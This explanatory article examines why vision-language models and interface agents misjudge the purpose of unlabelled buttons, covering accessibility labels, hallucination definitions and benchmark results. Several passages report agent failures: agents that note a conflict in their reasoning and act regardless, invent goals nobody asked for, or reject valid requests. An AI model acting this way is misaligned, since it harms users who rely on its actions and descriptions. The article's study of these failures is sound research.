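# Why vision-language models misjudge what unlabelled interface controls do, and how missing accessibility labels affect their reliability

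## How software names its controls, and what a model sees

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a screenshot, it can describe the screen, answer a question about it, or return the coordinates of a point to click. Blind people use these models to find out what a screen contains. Developers also use them to build computer-use agents, which operate software by clicking, typing and scrolling. Both uses depend on the model correctly interpreting controls, which are the buttons, tappable icons, checkboxes and text fields that a person can operate.

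A control on the screen usually also has an entry in a separate record, which the software keeps for programs that don't use the screen image. The entry should include a short text label naming the control, but developers often leave it out, especially on buttons that show only an icon. *Starting Android Accessibility*, Google's tutorial for app developers, lists missing labels among the common faults in Android apps. A model has to infer an unlabelled button's purpose from its pixels, its position and the surrounding structure, and may give an answer that is plausible but false.

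### One button in two programs

Take a button that shows a bin and no words, on a screen where someone is writing a message. Pressing it throws the draft away. On a web page, a developer could write the button in either of these ways:

```html
<button><svg>…</svg></button>
<button aria-label="Discard"><svg aria-hidden="true">…</svg></button>
```

Both lines draw the same bin, but they differ in the accessibility tree, the structured list of a page's elements that the browser builds alongside the visible page. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft from the consortium that sets web standards, covers how the browser fills in part of that tree. Each entry has a role, which is the type of element (button, link, checkbox). It may also have states, such as "checked" or "expanded", which change as people use the page, and an accessible name, a short text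 describing what the element is for. The browser passes all this to the operating system, where a screen reader retrieves it and either speaks it or sends it to a braille display.

In the first version of the bin button, HTML's button element supplies the role "button", as W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings* specifies, but nothing in the markup supplies a name. A screen reader will announce only "button", according to *Accessibility Tree*, a guide from the design team at the business-software company Workday. For the second version, a screen reader says "Discard button", or perhaps "push-button Discard", since the wording and order vary between screen readers.

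`aria-label` is part of ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of markup attributes that add or override roles, names and states in the accessibility tree. Developers need ARIA most when they build a control out of a general-purpose element. A `div` that looks like a button has the role "generic" in the tree, which doesn't show that it can be pressed until the developer adds `role="button"`.

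Android has its own vocabulary for the same arrangement. An icon button there is usually an `ImageButton`, and the developer names it in a field known as the content description:

```xml
<ImageButton android:src="@drawable/bin" />
<ImageButton android:src="@drawable/bin"
             android:contentDescription="@string/discard" />
```

Google's *Creating accessible apps*, an older training exercise, uses this same bin icon. TalkBack, the Android screen reader, announces it as an "unlabelled button" until the learner adds the description "Discard". The button then has a sensible name but still does nothing when tapped, because the sample app happens to contain no code to respond to taps. A label is the developer's statement about a control, and neither Android nor a browser checks it against the code behind the button.

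Google's *Content labels* advises developers to describe a control's action rather than its picture, so a bin icon should be labelled "Discard", not "bin". Google also tells them to leave out the word "button", since the screen reader already announces the control's type. When a Play button turns into a Pause button, they should change its description at the same moment.

For an Android text field, a developer instead provides hint text, such as "Enter your message", or uses the attribute `android:labelFor` to mark a nearby caption as the field's label. A content description is unsuitable here. Google warns in *Editable View labels* that it may interfere with how a screen reader handles text the user has typed.

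### How a browser arrives at a name

A web developer can name a control in several places at once, and the places may disagree. Browsers therefore follow a fixed order, which W3C specifies. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

1. If the element's role does not permit a name, the result is empty. Hidden elements also contribute nothing, unless a label or a label reference reaches them.
2. If the element has an `aria-labelledby` attribute, which points to other elements on the page, the browser collects the text of those elements in the order listed.
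3. Failing that, it takes the text of `aria-label`. A value made only of spaces counts as absent.
4. Next comes HTML's own labelling: the `alt` text of an image, or the `label` element of a form field.
5. For roles that allow it, buttons among them, the browser then goes through everything inside the element and joins up the text it finds, including text that the style sheet inserts.
6. Last comes the tooltip, the `title` attribute, which counts only if nothing else has produced a result.

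The browser generally uses the first source that yields any text as the control's name. If another control sits inside the label, such as a text box containing the "30" in "Delete drafts after 30 days", the browser includes that control's current value. The resulting name is a single string with no formatting.

The unlabelled bin button gets no name at any step, because its icon contains no text. An `aria-label` would give it a name at step 3, and an image inside the button with the `alt` text "Discard" would give it one during step 5. A tooltip would also work. The order of the steps means that a hidden label takes precedence over a visible one. Web.dev's *Labels and text alternatives* points out that `aria-label` overrides any text the button contains, so a button can display one word and present a different one to a screen reader.

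### What the guidelines require

Two criteria in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for web accessibility, apply to the bin icon, both at level A, the minimum. Criterion 4.1.2 requires that software can determine the name and role of every interface component from what the author supplied. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (Level A)* lists a control without such a name as a failure, even if sighted visitors recognise its icon at once.

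Under Criterion 1.1.1, a control that isn't text needs "a name that describes its purpose", according to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*. One example is a picture of the globe that two websites use as a link. The same picture should be named "International Travel" on the travel site and "International Campuses" on the university site.

Automated checks handle 4.1.2 far better than 1.1.1. W3C's test rule for buttons checks whether the accessible name is non-empty, so a button named "image" passes even though this placeholder label doesn't describe what the button does. W3C classes placeholder text and filenames as failures of 1.1.1, but it usually takes a person to notice them. Google says its own Accessibility Scanner can detect whether a control has a label but "cannot tell whether that label makes sense".

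W3C defines a "label" as something presented to every user, while a "name" may exist only for assistive technology. Most developers use "label" for any text that supplies the name, visible or not, and this broader usage is more practical for icon buttons.

### From screenshot to text

A vision-language model receives these names only if someone includes them in its input. A screenshot is just a grid of coloured pixels. Most models process it in roughly the following way.

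Software resizes the image and cuts it into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A neural network called the vision encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers. It also mixes information between patches, so the numbers for one corner of the bin reflect the rest of the icon and the toolbar around it. Another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, which are words and word fragments. The language model then processes the image tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

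In symbols, with *v* for the image tokens, *x* for the text of the request and *y*₁, *y*₂, … for the tokens of the answer:

*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *v*, *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *v*, *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *v*, *x*) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *v*, *x*)

This expression does not include the code that runs when someone presses the button. An accessible name can affect the answer only as part of *x*, as visible text in *v*, or indirectly, through examples that shaped the probabilities during training. The model produces coordinates the same way, typically as digits that the agent's software turns into a click.

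Icons also occupy very little of the input. The icon buttons in Google's tutorial are 24 units wide, or 72 pixels on a phone with three pixels per unit. If the phone's screen is 1,080 by 2,400 pixels and the software halves the screenshot's width and height to fit a size limit, the icon is 36 pixels wide and covers the area of about seven patches, out of roughly 3,300 for the whole screen.

### Three kinds of input

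*A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes between an interface's painted and declared layers. The painted layer is colour, shape and layout. The declared layer holds the controls, names, relationships and states in a form that software can recover. Assistive tools and agents work from either layer or both, and a missing label causes different problems in each case.

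A missing hidden label makes no difference to a model that receives only a screenshot, because the screenshot would not show the label. The two web versions of the bin button produce identical screenshots, so adding `aria-label` to the page will not help the model. It also has to work out from appearance which parts of the screen respond to a click.

The accessibility tree alone is the traditional input of a screen reader, and many agents receive a text version of it. For the message screen it might look like this:

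```
textbox "Message"
button "Send"
button
```

Here the missing label removes the only text about the button's purpose, and the bin itself is absent too. Only the button's role, its place in the order and its neighbours remain. A language model may guess that a nameless button after "Send" cancels or discards something, but it could also attach a file. The problem is worse in the sample app from Google's tutorial, where TalkBack announces both the "+" and "-" buttons as "Unlabelled, Button", although one undoes the other. Some agents also receive the developer's internal identifiers (in that app, `add_button` and `subtract_button`), which can reveal a button's purpose but aren't read out to screen reader users. Google's *Accessibility for agents*, from May 2026, says that missing labels can stop both blind users and agents from completing a task.

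An agent that receives both the accessibility tree and a screenshot can match a name in the tree with a shape in the image. If the label is missing, the tree still identifies the element as a button and often gives its position, but the agent has to infer its purpose from the pixels. A common variant is the marked screenshot, in which software draws numbered boxes over the elements it has found. Gao notes that these marks list the candidates for action, which raw pixels do not, but the model still has to work out what a numbered bin icon does. The tree and the screenshot can also differ. Under W3C rules, elements that are off screen or behind another object stay in the tree, and a hidden label may contradict the visible text.

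Screen readers have also begun to combine the inputs. According to Google, TalkBack automatically runs icon or text recognition when it reaches an unlabelled button or image, provided its icon library is installed, so users may now hear more than the "unlabelled button" described in the tutorials. On Pixel 9 and later phones, TalkBack can also generate image descriptions with generative AI. One setting restricts these to unlabelled images, where the developer has left no text to compare them with. Google's *Use image descriptions in TalkBack* warns that some results may be inaccurate.

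### Grounding and functionality captioning

Researchers give models two kinds of tasks involving controls. In grounding, the model receives a description, such as "discard the draft", and must return the location of the matching control, in this case the bin icon. In functionality captioning, the model receives a control, marked by a box or a pair of coordinates, and must state what it does or what will happen when someone uses it.

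A model can do well at grounding instructions and still do poorly at captioning controls. A screen has a limited number of controls, so a model can often ground an instruction by elimination, choosing the bin because "Send" and the text field are clearly wrong. For an instruction such as "tap the bin icon", recognising the shape is enough. In captioning, the model has to describe what the control does without a set of options to choose from. The bin might discard a draft, delete a saved message or open a folder of deleted items, and the model must pick one of these or report that the function is unclear. A good grounding score is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify what controls do.

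An accurate label makes both tasks easier for a model that receives the accessibility tree. The model can ground an instruction largely by matching it to the name "Discard", and it can start a caption from a word the developer chose, though "Discard" alone leaves open whether the draft can be recovered. Experiments would have to establish how much this improves accuracy in practice. A grounding error makes an agent click the wrong control, which may at least produce a visible result, but a blind user who hears a wrong caption may have no independent way to check it before pressing the button.

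## What counts as hallucinating a control's purpose

A model hallucinates a control's purpose when it states, as fact, a function that the control does not have. If the bin button deletes a draft and a model describes it as archiving the draft, that is a hallucinated purpose. Four conditions make the definition exact:

1. The control exists, and the model is describing the right one.
2. The answer names a function, meaning something that happens when a person uses the control.
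3. The answer presents that function as fact.
4. The function is wrong for this app in its current state, and the model did not copy it from a label in its input.

To test whether a model has hallucinated a button's purpose, someone presses the button and sees what happens. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *VenusBench-GD* when they wrote questions about controls' functions. They gave a model screenshots from before and after a click, had it propose what the control did, and asked people to check the result.

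Other definitions use the screenshot as the standard. *VGA* (Ziyang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on hallucination in interfaces, defines a hallucination as an answer that doesn't match the visual content. This definition works for colours and visible text but badly for functions, because a screenshot of a bin icon rarely shows what the icon will do.

### Errors that are easy to mistake for it

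| Error | Example on the message screen |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated purpose | The model reports that the bin archives the draft, when it deletes it. |
| Similar control chosen | Asked for the button that deletes the draft, the model picks another bin, which removes an attachment. |
| Absent control invented | Asked for a "Schedule" button that the screen lacks, the model returns coordinates anyway. |
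| Coordinates missed | The model settles on the right bin, but its click lands beside it. |
| Shape without function | The model answers "a bin icon". |
| Wrong label repeated | The developer labelled the bin "Archive", and the model repeats the word. |

Published categories don't match these distinctions. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of interface agents into eight types. Four concern perception: misreading the state of the whole screen, seeing an element that isn't there, getting an element's attributes wrong, and getting its relation to other elements wrong. The other four concern reasoning, such as ignoring an instruction or contradicting earlier steps. A hallucinated purpose is an attribute error, but so is a mistake about a button's colour, so a count of attribute errors can't show how often models get a control's function wrong.

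Missed clicks cause the most confusion about what counts as hallucination. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail, uses the term "grounding error" only when the model's reasoning identifies the correct target but its action misses. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, call a near miss a "biased hallucination", although they accept that the model has usually recognised the icon. They found that the small agent model ShowUI-2B hit the target 75.9% of the time on a standard test, and that more than a third of its misses landed just outside the target.

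Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, found a similar result with instructions that depend on spatial relations, such as "left of" or "below". None of the 19 models they tested put more than 32% of its answers inside the correct box. But for four of the seven relations, answers that landed on a candidate element were on the right one 82–90% of the time. Most failures were answers that missed every candidate. A low grounding score may therefore reflect inaccurate pointing as much as poor understanding. *UIAnchor* (2026) attributes over half of agents' failures to perception, but that figure combines missed targets with misread icons.

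An answer that gives only a control's shape is incomplete, not false. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which uses a dataset of photographs, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues judge whether a description is true of the image and ignore what it leaves out. "A gear" passes that test but tells a blind user little. Recognising a control's shape is also easier than recognising its function. In VenusBench-GD, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B located 83.3% of controls from a description of their appearance but 47.7% from a description of their function, although the two test sets have different targets.

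When a model repeats a wrong label, the error is the developer's. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, so an answer can be false without being a hallucination. A user who presses the mislabelled bin icon is still misled, but the remedy is to correct the label. If the model also has a screenshot that contradicts the label, the best answer would mention both the label and what the screenshot shows.

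One response can contain several of these errors. In an example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), the instruction was to click the button above a date. The model's reasoning identified a grey heart-shaped button and included the claim that clicking it would save a cooking activity to the user's favourites. *GUI-Perturbed* classes this as "goal hallucination" because nobody had asked to save anything. That classification doesn't depend on whether the button actually saves to favourites.

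### Three hard cases

Suppose a model sees only the bin and asserts, correctly but without evidence, that it deletes the draft. Under the definition above, this is not a hallucinated purpose, because the control has that function. Mickus and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, since they include any factual claim that cannot be verified from the image.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the two standards formally. Under *faithfulness*, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under *factual correctness*, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. A lucky guess therefore fails the first standard but passes the second. The choice of standard affects published results. The team had people label 900 answers to text questions for factual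 correctness, and most automated judges agreed more closely with those labels when the prompt asked for factual correctness instead of faithfulness. Tests of controls should count lucky guesses separately because, although they do no harm on one screen, the same habit of guessing will produce false answers on others.

A hedged guess such as "This may delete the draft" doesn't state a fact, so it isn't a hallucinated purpose even if the button archives the draft. Mickus and colleagues likewise tell annotators to leave phrases such as "it looks like" unmarked. But the hedge has to cover the function. "This looks like a bin, which deletes the draft" hedges what the icon shows but states the button's function as fact. Hedging also matters little if an agent clicks regardless. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that mention a conflict in their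 reasoning and then output the action anyway.

A model hallucinates a control's purpose when it describes a function that is right in most apps but wrong in this one, even if the guess is reasonable. *UIAnchor* gives the example of a button that a user expects to mean "favourite" but that saves an item for later, shares it or adds it to a shopping cart. A model that says the shopping-cart version "adds to favourites" has hallucinated its purpose.

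The obvious objection is that nobody could have known from the screenshot. Jin and colleagues build this into their definition, which compares an agent with the best that any agent could do with the same information. An action *a* counts as hallucinated if

π(*a* | *s*) > π(*a*\* | *s*)  and  *Q*(*s*, *a*\*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > δ

Here *s* is the information available to the agent, π is the probability that the agent assigns to an action, and *a*\* is the best action given *s*. *Q* is the expected reward from taking an action and then continuing as well as possible, and δ is a tolerance. If two apps show identical screens but need different clicks, no agent that sees only the screen can be right in both, and the definition doesn't count the resulting loss against it. Nobody can compute the best possible policy, so Jin and colleagues use human experts with the same limited view instead.

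This is fair to an agent that has to click something. But a model describing a control can always express uncertainty, for example by answering "probably adds to favourites", so missing information excuses a wrong guess but not presenting it as fact.

### GUI-HalluBench

Zhang, Jing and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (GUI means graphical user interface), built a benchmark for two of the errors in the table. They call choosing a similar control "confusion hallucination" and inventing an absent one "fabricated hallucination". Tao and colleagues instead use "confusion hallucination" for a click that lands near no icon. The paper appeared at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, which lists it as *Exposing and Evaluating Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*.

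The team started from about 5,000 phone, web and desktop screens. The English ones came from existing datasets, and the team collected the Chinese ones by hand from popular types of app. Detection software and human reviewers listed the icons and text on each screen. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max) then generated questions likely to mislead a model, and annotators selected and edited them. Three more people checked each result, and all three agreed 96.7% of the time. The benchmark has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese items, about 40% confusion and 60% fabrication.

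A typical confusion item asks for the "Tennis" icon on a screen that also has "Table Tennis". A fabrication item might ask for a "Bus Ticket" icon where there is none. Each type has its own score:

- *Localisation accuracy* is the share of confusion items for which the model finds the right element.
- *Rejection rate* is the share of fabrication items for which the model declines to give a location.

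The overall figure is the plain average of both scores in both languages.

| Model | Localisation, English | Rejection, English | Localisation, Chinese | Rejection, Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 67.8% | 64.4% | 69.6% | 66.0% |
| – parse-first prompt | 65.3% | 68.5% | 66.6% | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| – fine-tuned | 69.1% | 74.3% | 71.7% | 76.9% | 73.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% | 67.4% | 63.7% | 64.9% |
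| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.5% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 50.7% | 71.6% | 49.5% | 70.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 67.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | 48.1% | 66.7% | 45.5% | 65.9% | 56.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 50.8% | 41.1% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 45.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the best average of the 14 unmodified models, yet it failed to reject about three in ten requests for elements that weren't there. The averages need careful interpretation because a program that refused every request would score 0% on localisation and 100% on rejection, giving it an average of 50%, higher than six of the 14 models.

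The prompt is a bigger problem. It specifies that the output "must be only" the coordinates that match a description, and it includes no warning that the element may be missing. On fabrication items, a model gets credit only if it breaks that format to indicate that there is no such element. The rejection rate therefore depends on both whether the model detects the absence and whether it departs from its instructions to report it.

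The benchmark also tests grounding, which means locating a control from a description, and has no captioning items that show a model a control and ask what it does. One item chosen by annotators asks for a nonexistent "Security Lock" on a phone's control-centre screen, where the only lock icon was more likely to control screen rotation. A model that returns that icon may have misread its purpose or may have picked the nearest match because the prompt demanded coordinates, and it gets the same score either way. Skill at one task needn't carry over to the other. According to *AutoGUI-v2* (2026), training on interfaces helps models locate controls, while large commercial models are better at explaining them.

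### Does poor parsing cause these errors?

Zhang and colleagues argue that it does. They define parsing as listing every element on the screen with its meaning and location, and the benchmark scores parsing separately. Precision is the share of the model's listed elements that match real ones, and recall is the share of real elements that the model finds. For matched elements, *function similarity* compares the model's description with the reference by turning both into vectors and measuring the angle between them.

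Models that parse well tend to hallucinate less. Across the eleven unmodified models with both kinds of score, the rank correlation between parsing and hallucination averages is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. For rejection alone, it is only about 0.4. GPT-4o is the clearest exception, with the second-worst parsing average of the eleven (20.2%) but the second-best rejection rate in English (69.4%).

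A correlation across models cannot establish the cause. A model with more training on screenshots would probably do better at both tasks, even if neither depended on the other. A stronger test would be to give one model the human-checked list of elements and see whether its errors fall.

Function similarity, the measure closest to a control's purpose, correlates more weakly with the hallucination scores than precision and recall do. Zhang and colleagues explain that their hallucination items depend more on detecting elements than on describing them. That is plausible, and it makes the parsing result weak evidence about hallucinated purposes. Function similarity also ignores every element that a model misses, so UI-TARS-7B scored 70.7% in English despite finding fewer than 5% of the elements. Similar wording can also hide a difference in function, as with "play song" and "play next song".

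### The two remedies

The simpler remedy is a parse-first prompt, which tells the model to list all the elements with their meanings and coordinates before it answers. It raised the averages of the four models tested by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Localisation rose by about 2.5 points on average and rejection by about 1.3, although Zhang and colleagues write that the effect is clearest in the rejection rates. The larger gain in localisation makes sense, since a list of elements helps the model separate "Tennis" from "Table Tennis", while the prompt still demands coordinates and offers no way to refuse. If poor parsing were the main cause of the errors, the prompt might have helped more. But a model that parses badly will also write a bad list, so the small gain doesn't refute that explanation.

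Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, helped more, raising Qwen3-VL-8B from 66.0% to 73.0% and InternVL3.5-8B from 63.2% to 69.1%. The training set included 10,000 screens with confusion and fabrication questions, along with 20,000 parsing examples and about 1.2 million items from public datasets. The team reports no run without the confusion and fabrication questions, so their share of the gain is unknown. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the question style, because the team wrote these questions by much the same method as the test questions, though from different screens. Even after training, Qwen3-VL-8B failed to reject about a quarter of the English requests for absent elements.

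### Newer models and other set-ups

The commercial models in GUI-HalluBench are several generations old. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have also since replaced, on instructions that conflicted with the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button was blue. GPT-5 correctly stopped and reported the problem in 1.14% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.50%. When the prompt included an instruction to check first whether the task was feasible, these rates rose to 48.40% and 42.16%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Because the test didn't use captions, it doesn't measure how often models hallucinate a control's purpose, but it does show how much a refusal score can depend on the prompt.

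Some models fail to refuse impossible requests even when the prompt explicitly allows it. The VenusBench-GD prompt lets models answer such requests with the coordinates [-1, -1], but 13 of the 18 interface-specialised models never used this answer correctly. One of them, UI-TARS-7B, rejected about 40% of the absent elements in GUI-HalluBench without being given a refusal option. Results for the same model also vary between teams. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.78% on VenusBench-GD's refusal items in the benchmark's own paper and 19.24% in tests by Huang and colleagues.

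Studies that report how often an agent rejects impossible instructions should also report how often it rejects possible ones. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) reports both, using 54 impossible and 510 possible instructions, because an agent that often rejects valid requests is frustrating to use.

Jin and colleagues measured hallucination more broadly, using other models as judges. On a pool of error-prone requests, the judge that had best matched human experts' labels found hallucinations in 57.5% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That fell to 25.0% after the model was trained further on 9,000 examples that taught it to observe, reason and check before acting. The judges sometimes disagreed. One put GUI-Owl-7B's rate before that training at 54.5%, and another put it at 39.0%. All these rates combine the eight error types, so they also do not show how often a model invents a function for a control it has correctly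 found.

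## Why appearance does not settle what a control does

A model can find the right control, see it perfectly and still be wrong about what it does. Better vision would prevent some of these errors but not all of them. The argument has three steps:

1. The same picture stands for different functions in different apps.
2. What a control does depends on the app's code and current state, and a screenshot may not show either.
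3. A model has only its input to go on. If two screens look the same, it will give the same answer for both, or the same mix of answers, and some of those answers will be wrong if the functions differ.

Icons that look alike can do different things. Haque and Csallner (2024), in *Inferring Alt-text For UI Icons With Large Language Models During App Development*, give the example of two screens with similar minus icons in Rico, a public collection of mobile app screens. One icon zooms out and the other lowers the volume. *HATS* (2026), which describes a way to generate training data for interface agents, gives the example of a "+" button that creates a folder in one context and adds a contact in another.

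These examples show only that a cropped icon isn't enough to show what a control does. Someone who saw the whole screen could probably tell a zoom control from a volume control. Haque and Csallner conclude that software should interpret an icon in the context of its screen.

Even a full screenshot may not show what a control does. *HATS* lists a "Save" button that behaves differently depending on whether the user is editing an item or creating one. A screenshot could not show that the bin button in Google's tutorial app does nothing. Two messaging apps could have identical bin buttons, one that moves a draft to a recoverable folder and one that deletes it permanently.

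The third step is why Jin and colleagues' definition excuses some errors. Suppose those two message apps are equally common and have identical screens. Either answer, "erases it for good" or "moves it to a folder", is right for one app and wrong for the other, so a model's average accuracy over the two can't exceed 50%, however sharp the image.

How much error is unavoidable depends on how detailed the answer must be. "Removes the draft" is correct for both apps, but if the user needs to know whether the draft can be recovered, no single answer is correct for both.

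### A worked example

Suppose an arrow that curves to the left undoes the last change in 50% of its uses across all apps, replies to a message in 30% and returns to the previous screen in 20%. These fictitious figures are the prior probabilities. A model that sees only the arrow does best by always answering "undo", which is right half the time.

Now suppose the model can also read nearby text. A person's name appears beside 10% of the undo arrows, 70% of the reply arrows and 20% of the back arrows. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of seeing a name with that function, then divides by the total:

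*p*(reply | name) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.30 = 70%

When the screen shows a name, the best answer changes to "reply", which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise it is still "undo", which is right 64% of the time. Names appear on 30% of screens, so the best achievable accuracy over all screens is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 64%, or about 66%.

Finally, suppose the developer adds a label, and that labels name the right function 90% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 5% of the time, regardless of the nearby text. The label "Reply" next to a person's name raises the probability of that function to 98%. Over all screens, always following the label is the best strategy and gives an accuracy of 90%.

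| Evidence on this screen | Undo | Reply | Go back | Best accuracy over all screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow only | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Arrow and a person's name | 17% | 70% | 13% | 66% |
| Arrow, name and the label "Reply" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 90% |

In general, with *f* for the possible functions and *e* for the possible evidence:

best accuracy = Σₑ max_f *p*(*f*, *e*)

For each possible piece of evidence, the model picks the most probable function, and the formula adds up how often that choice is right. New evidence can't lower this ceiling, and raises it only if it sometimes changes the best answer. If only half of the labels were right, with the errors split evenly between the other two functions, the model would do best to ignore them, and accuracy would stay at 66%. Labels therefore have to be fairly reliable to improve on what a model can already infer from the screen.

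Real models may fall well short of the highest possible accuracy because they miss nearby text or misjudge how common each function is. A single wrong answer doesn't show whether a better model could have avoided it.

Some systems already use nearby text in this way. *UIAnchor* describes a system that links each icon to the closest text within 60 pixels. If that text is informative, such as "Share", the system takes the icon's function from it. Otherwise, a fine-tuned Florence-2 vision model predicts the function from the icon and the area around it, and attaches a confidence score. A fixed distance is a crude rule, though, because 60 pixels can be less than the width of a single phone icon, and the closest text in a crowded toolbar may belong to a different control.

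### What AutoGUI-v2 measured

*AutoGUI-v2*, published in April 2026, tests models on parts of the screen that look alike but do different things. Of its 2,753 tasks from six operating systems, 889 concern whole regions, such as toolbars, and 1,864 concern single elements. To build the element tasks, the team used software to detect the elements in each screenshot and group those that looked similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the members of each group looked alike but had different functions. The final groups had two to five members.

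The captioning part has 788 questions about interface elements. Each question gives the model a screenshot with a red box around one element, and the model has to choose what will happen after an action such as a click, drag or hover. The wrong options describe either what lookalike elements do or unrelated functions from elsewhere on the screen.

| Model | Correct | Chose a lookalike's function | Chose an unrelated function |
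|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 16.9% | 16.6% |
| o3 | 65.4% | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | 64.8% | 20.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.3% | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1% | 27.2% | 15.7% |

With 788 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. Gemini may also have an advantage because it generated the function descriptions behind the questions.

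*AutoGUI-v2* concludes that plausible distractors mislead models and that the models' errors are not random. All the models chose lookalikes more often than unrelated functions, but for GPT-5 the difference was 0.3 points, or about two questions. The significance of such an even split depends on how many options of each kind there were. If a question had one lookalike and three unrelated options, random errors would favour the unrelated ones three to one, so an even split would show that the model strongly favours lookalikes. If it had three lookalikes and one unrelated option, an even split would show that the model favours the unrelated option.

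The group sizes imply between one and four lookalikes per question, and a sample question about regions has four options, all from a single group of lookalikes. But *AutoGUI-v2* doesn't give the number of unrelated options, so readers can't calculate what score a model would get by guessing. Comparisons between models are safer because all the models answered the same questions. Qwen3-VL-8B chose lookalikes much more often than GPT-5 did but chose unrelated functions about equally often, so almost all of the difference in their accuracy comes from lookalikes.

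Hidden code may help explain why models predict the effects of typing more accurately than those of clicking or hovering. GPT-5 predicted the outcome correctly in 91.4% of cases for typing, 59.0% for left-clicks and 56.0% for hovering. Gemini's scores were 89.3%, 66.0% and 61.5%. Typing in a text field has much the same effect in every app, whereas a click runs whatever code the developer attached to the control. *AutoGUI-v2* offers a different explanation, that models do best on actions with obvious visual effects. Both could be true, and the actions also involved different elements, so these results can't show how much each explanation contributes.

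The team also inspected 30 captioning failures by Gemini. In one, Gemini predicted that clicking an app's icon in the system tray would return the user to the app, but the click minimised its window. Such an icon often does either, depending on whether the window is already in front. In another, Gemini confused the alignment buttons in a spreadsheet program. That error looks avoidable, since alignment icons normally show how the text will line up.

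### Grounding by function

Another 1,076 tasks ask models to locate an element from a description of its function. The team also tested the models with descriptions of the same elements' appearance. The team reports that every model did worse with descriptions of function, and most of the results support this. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, found 80.7% of elements by appearance and 71.1% by function. Gemini is a clear exception, with 55.5% by appearance and 67.7% by function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better by function, but both of its scores were below 7%.

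Gemini's result may again reflect its role in writing the descriptions. It also shows that grounding by function isn't harder for every model. The general gap may therefore come partly from training, since many interface models learn to locate controls from short descriptions of appearance or from direct instructions.

Inaccurate pointing also lowers these scores, as it does in other grounding tests. GPT-5 located only 3.8% of elements when given their functions, but chose the right outcome for 66.5% of elements in the captioning questions. The team inspected 30 of Gemini's grounding failures and attributed 90% to faulty reasoning, typically about coordinates, and 10% to misunderstanding the function.

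Some figures need correcting. GLM-4.5V's accuracy by function is 67.4% in one table and 24.4% in another, and GUI-R1-7B's is 54.1% in one and 45.4% in the other. In the first table, GUI-R1-7B has the same three benchmark scores as UI-TARS-1.5, which suggests a copying error.

*AutoGUI-v2* also reports that models locate an element more accurately when it has more neighbours. It counts the other elements in an area three times as wide and high as the target, then divides the tasks into sparse, medium and dense thirds. Gemini scored 64.8% in the sparse third and 73.8% in the dense third, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.9% and 79.2%. Of the 20 models tested, 18 did best in the dense third.

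The paper's explanation is that neighbours help to show what an element does, as the person's name did for the arrow. That is plausible, but the measure is flawed because the area in which neighbours are counted grows with the target. Large elements will therefore tend to have more neighbours, and they are also easier to hit. Dense groups may also contain more standard controls, such as formatting buttons. A better test would be to hide the neighbours in the same screenshots and check whether accuracy falls.

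### Where the correct answers came from

Gemini wrote *AutoGUI-v2*'s function descriptions from screenshots and people then checked them, but neither step required pressing the controls. The earlier *AutoGUI* (2025) instead had language models infer each function from how the screen changed after an interaction.

A description written from a screenshot can contain the same error that the benchmark is meant to detect. If a bin icon looks as though it deletes a draft but archives it instead, Gemini and the human checkers may accept "deletes the draft", and a model that gives this answer will get credit. The 30–34% error rates of the three leading models therefore can't be used to estimate unavoidable error, because they include mistakes that a better model would not make and leave out cases where a model made the same mistake as Gemini and the checkers.

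### Familiar icons

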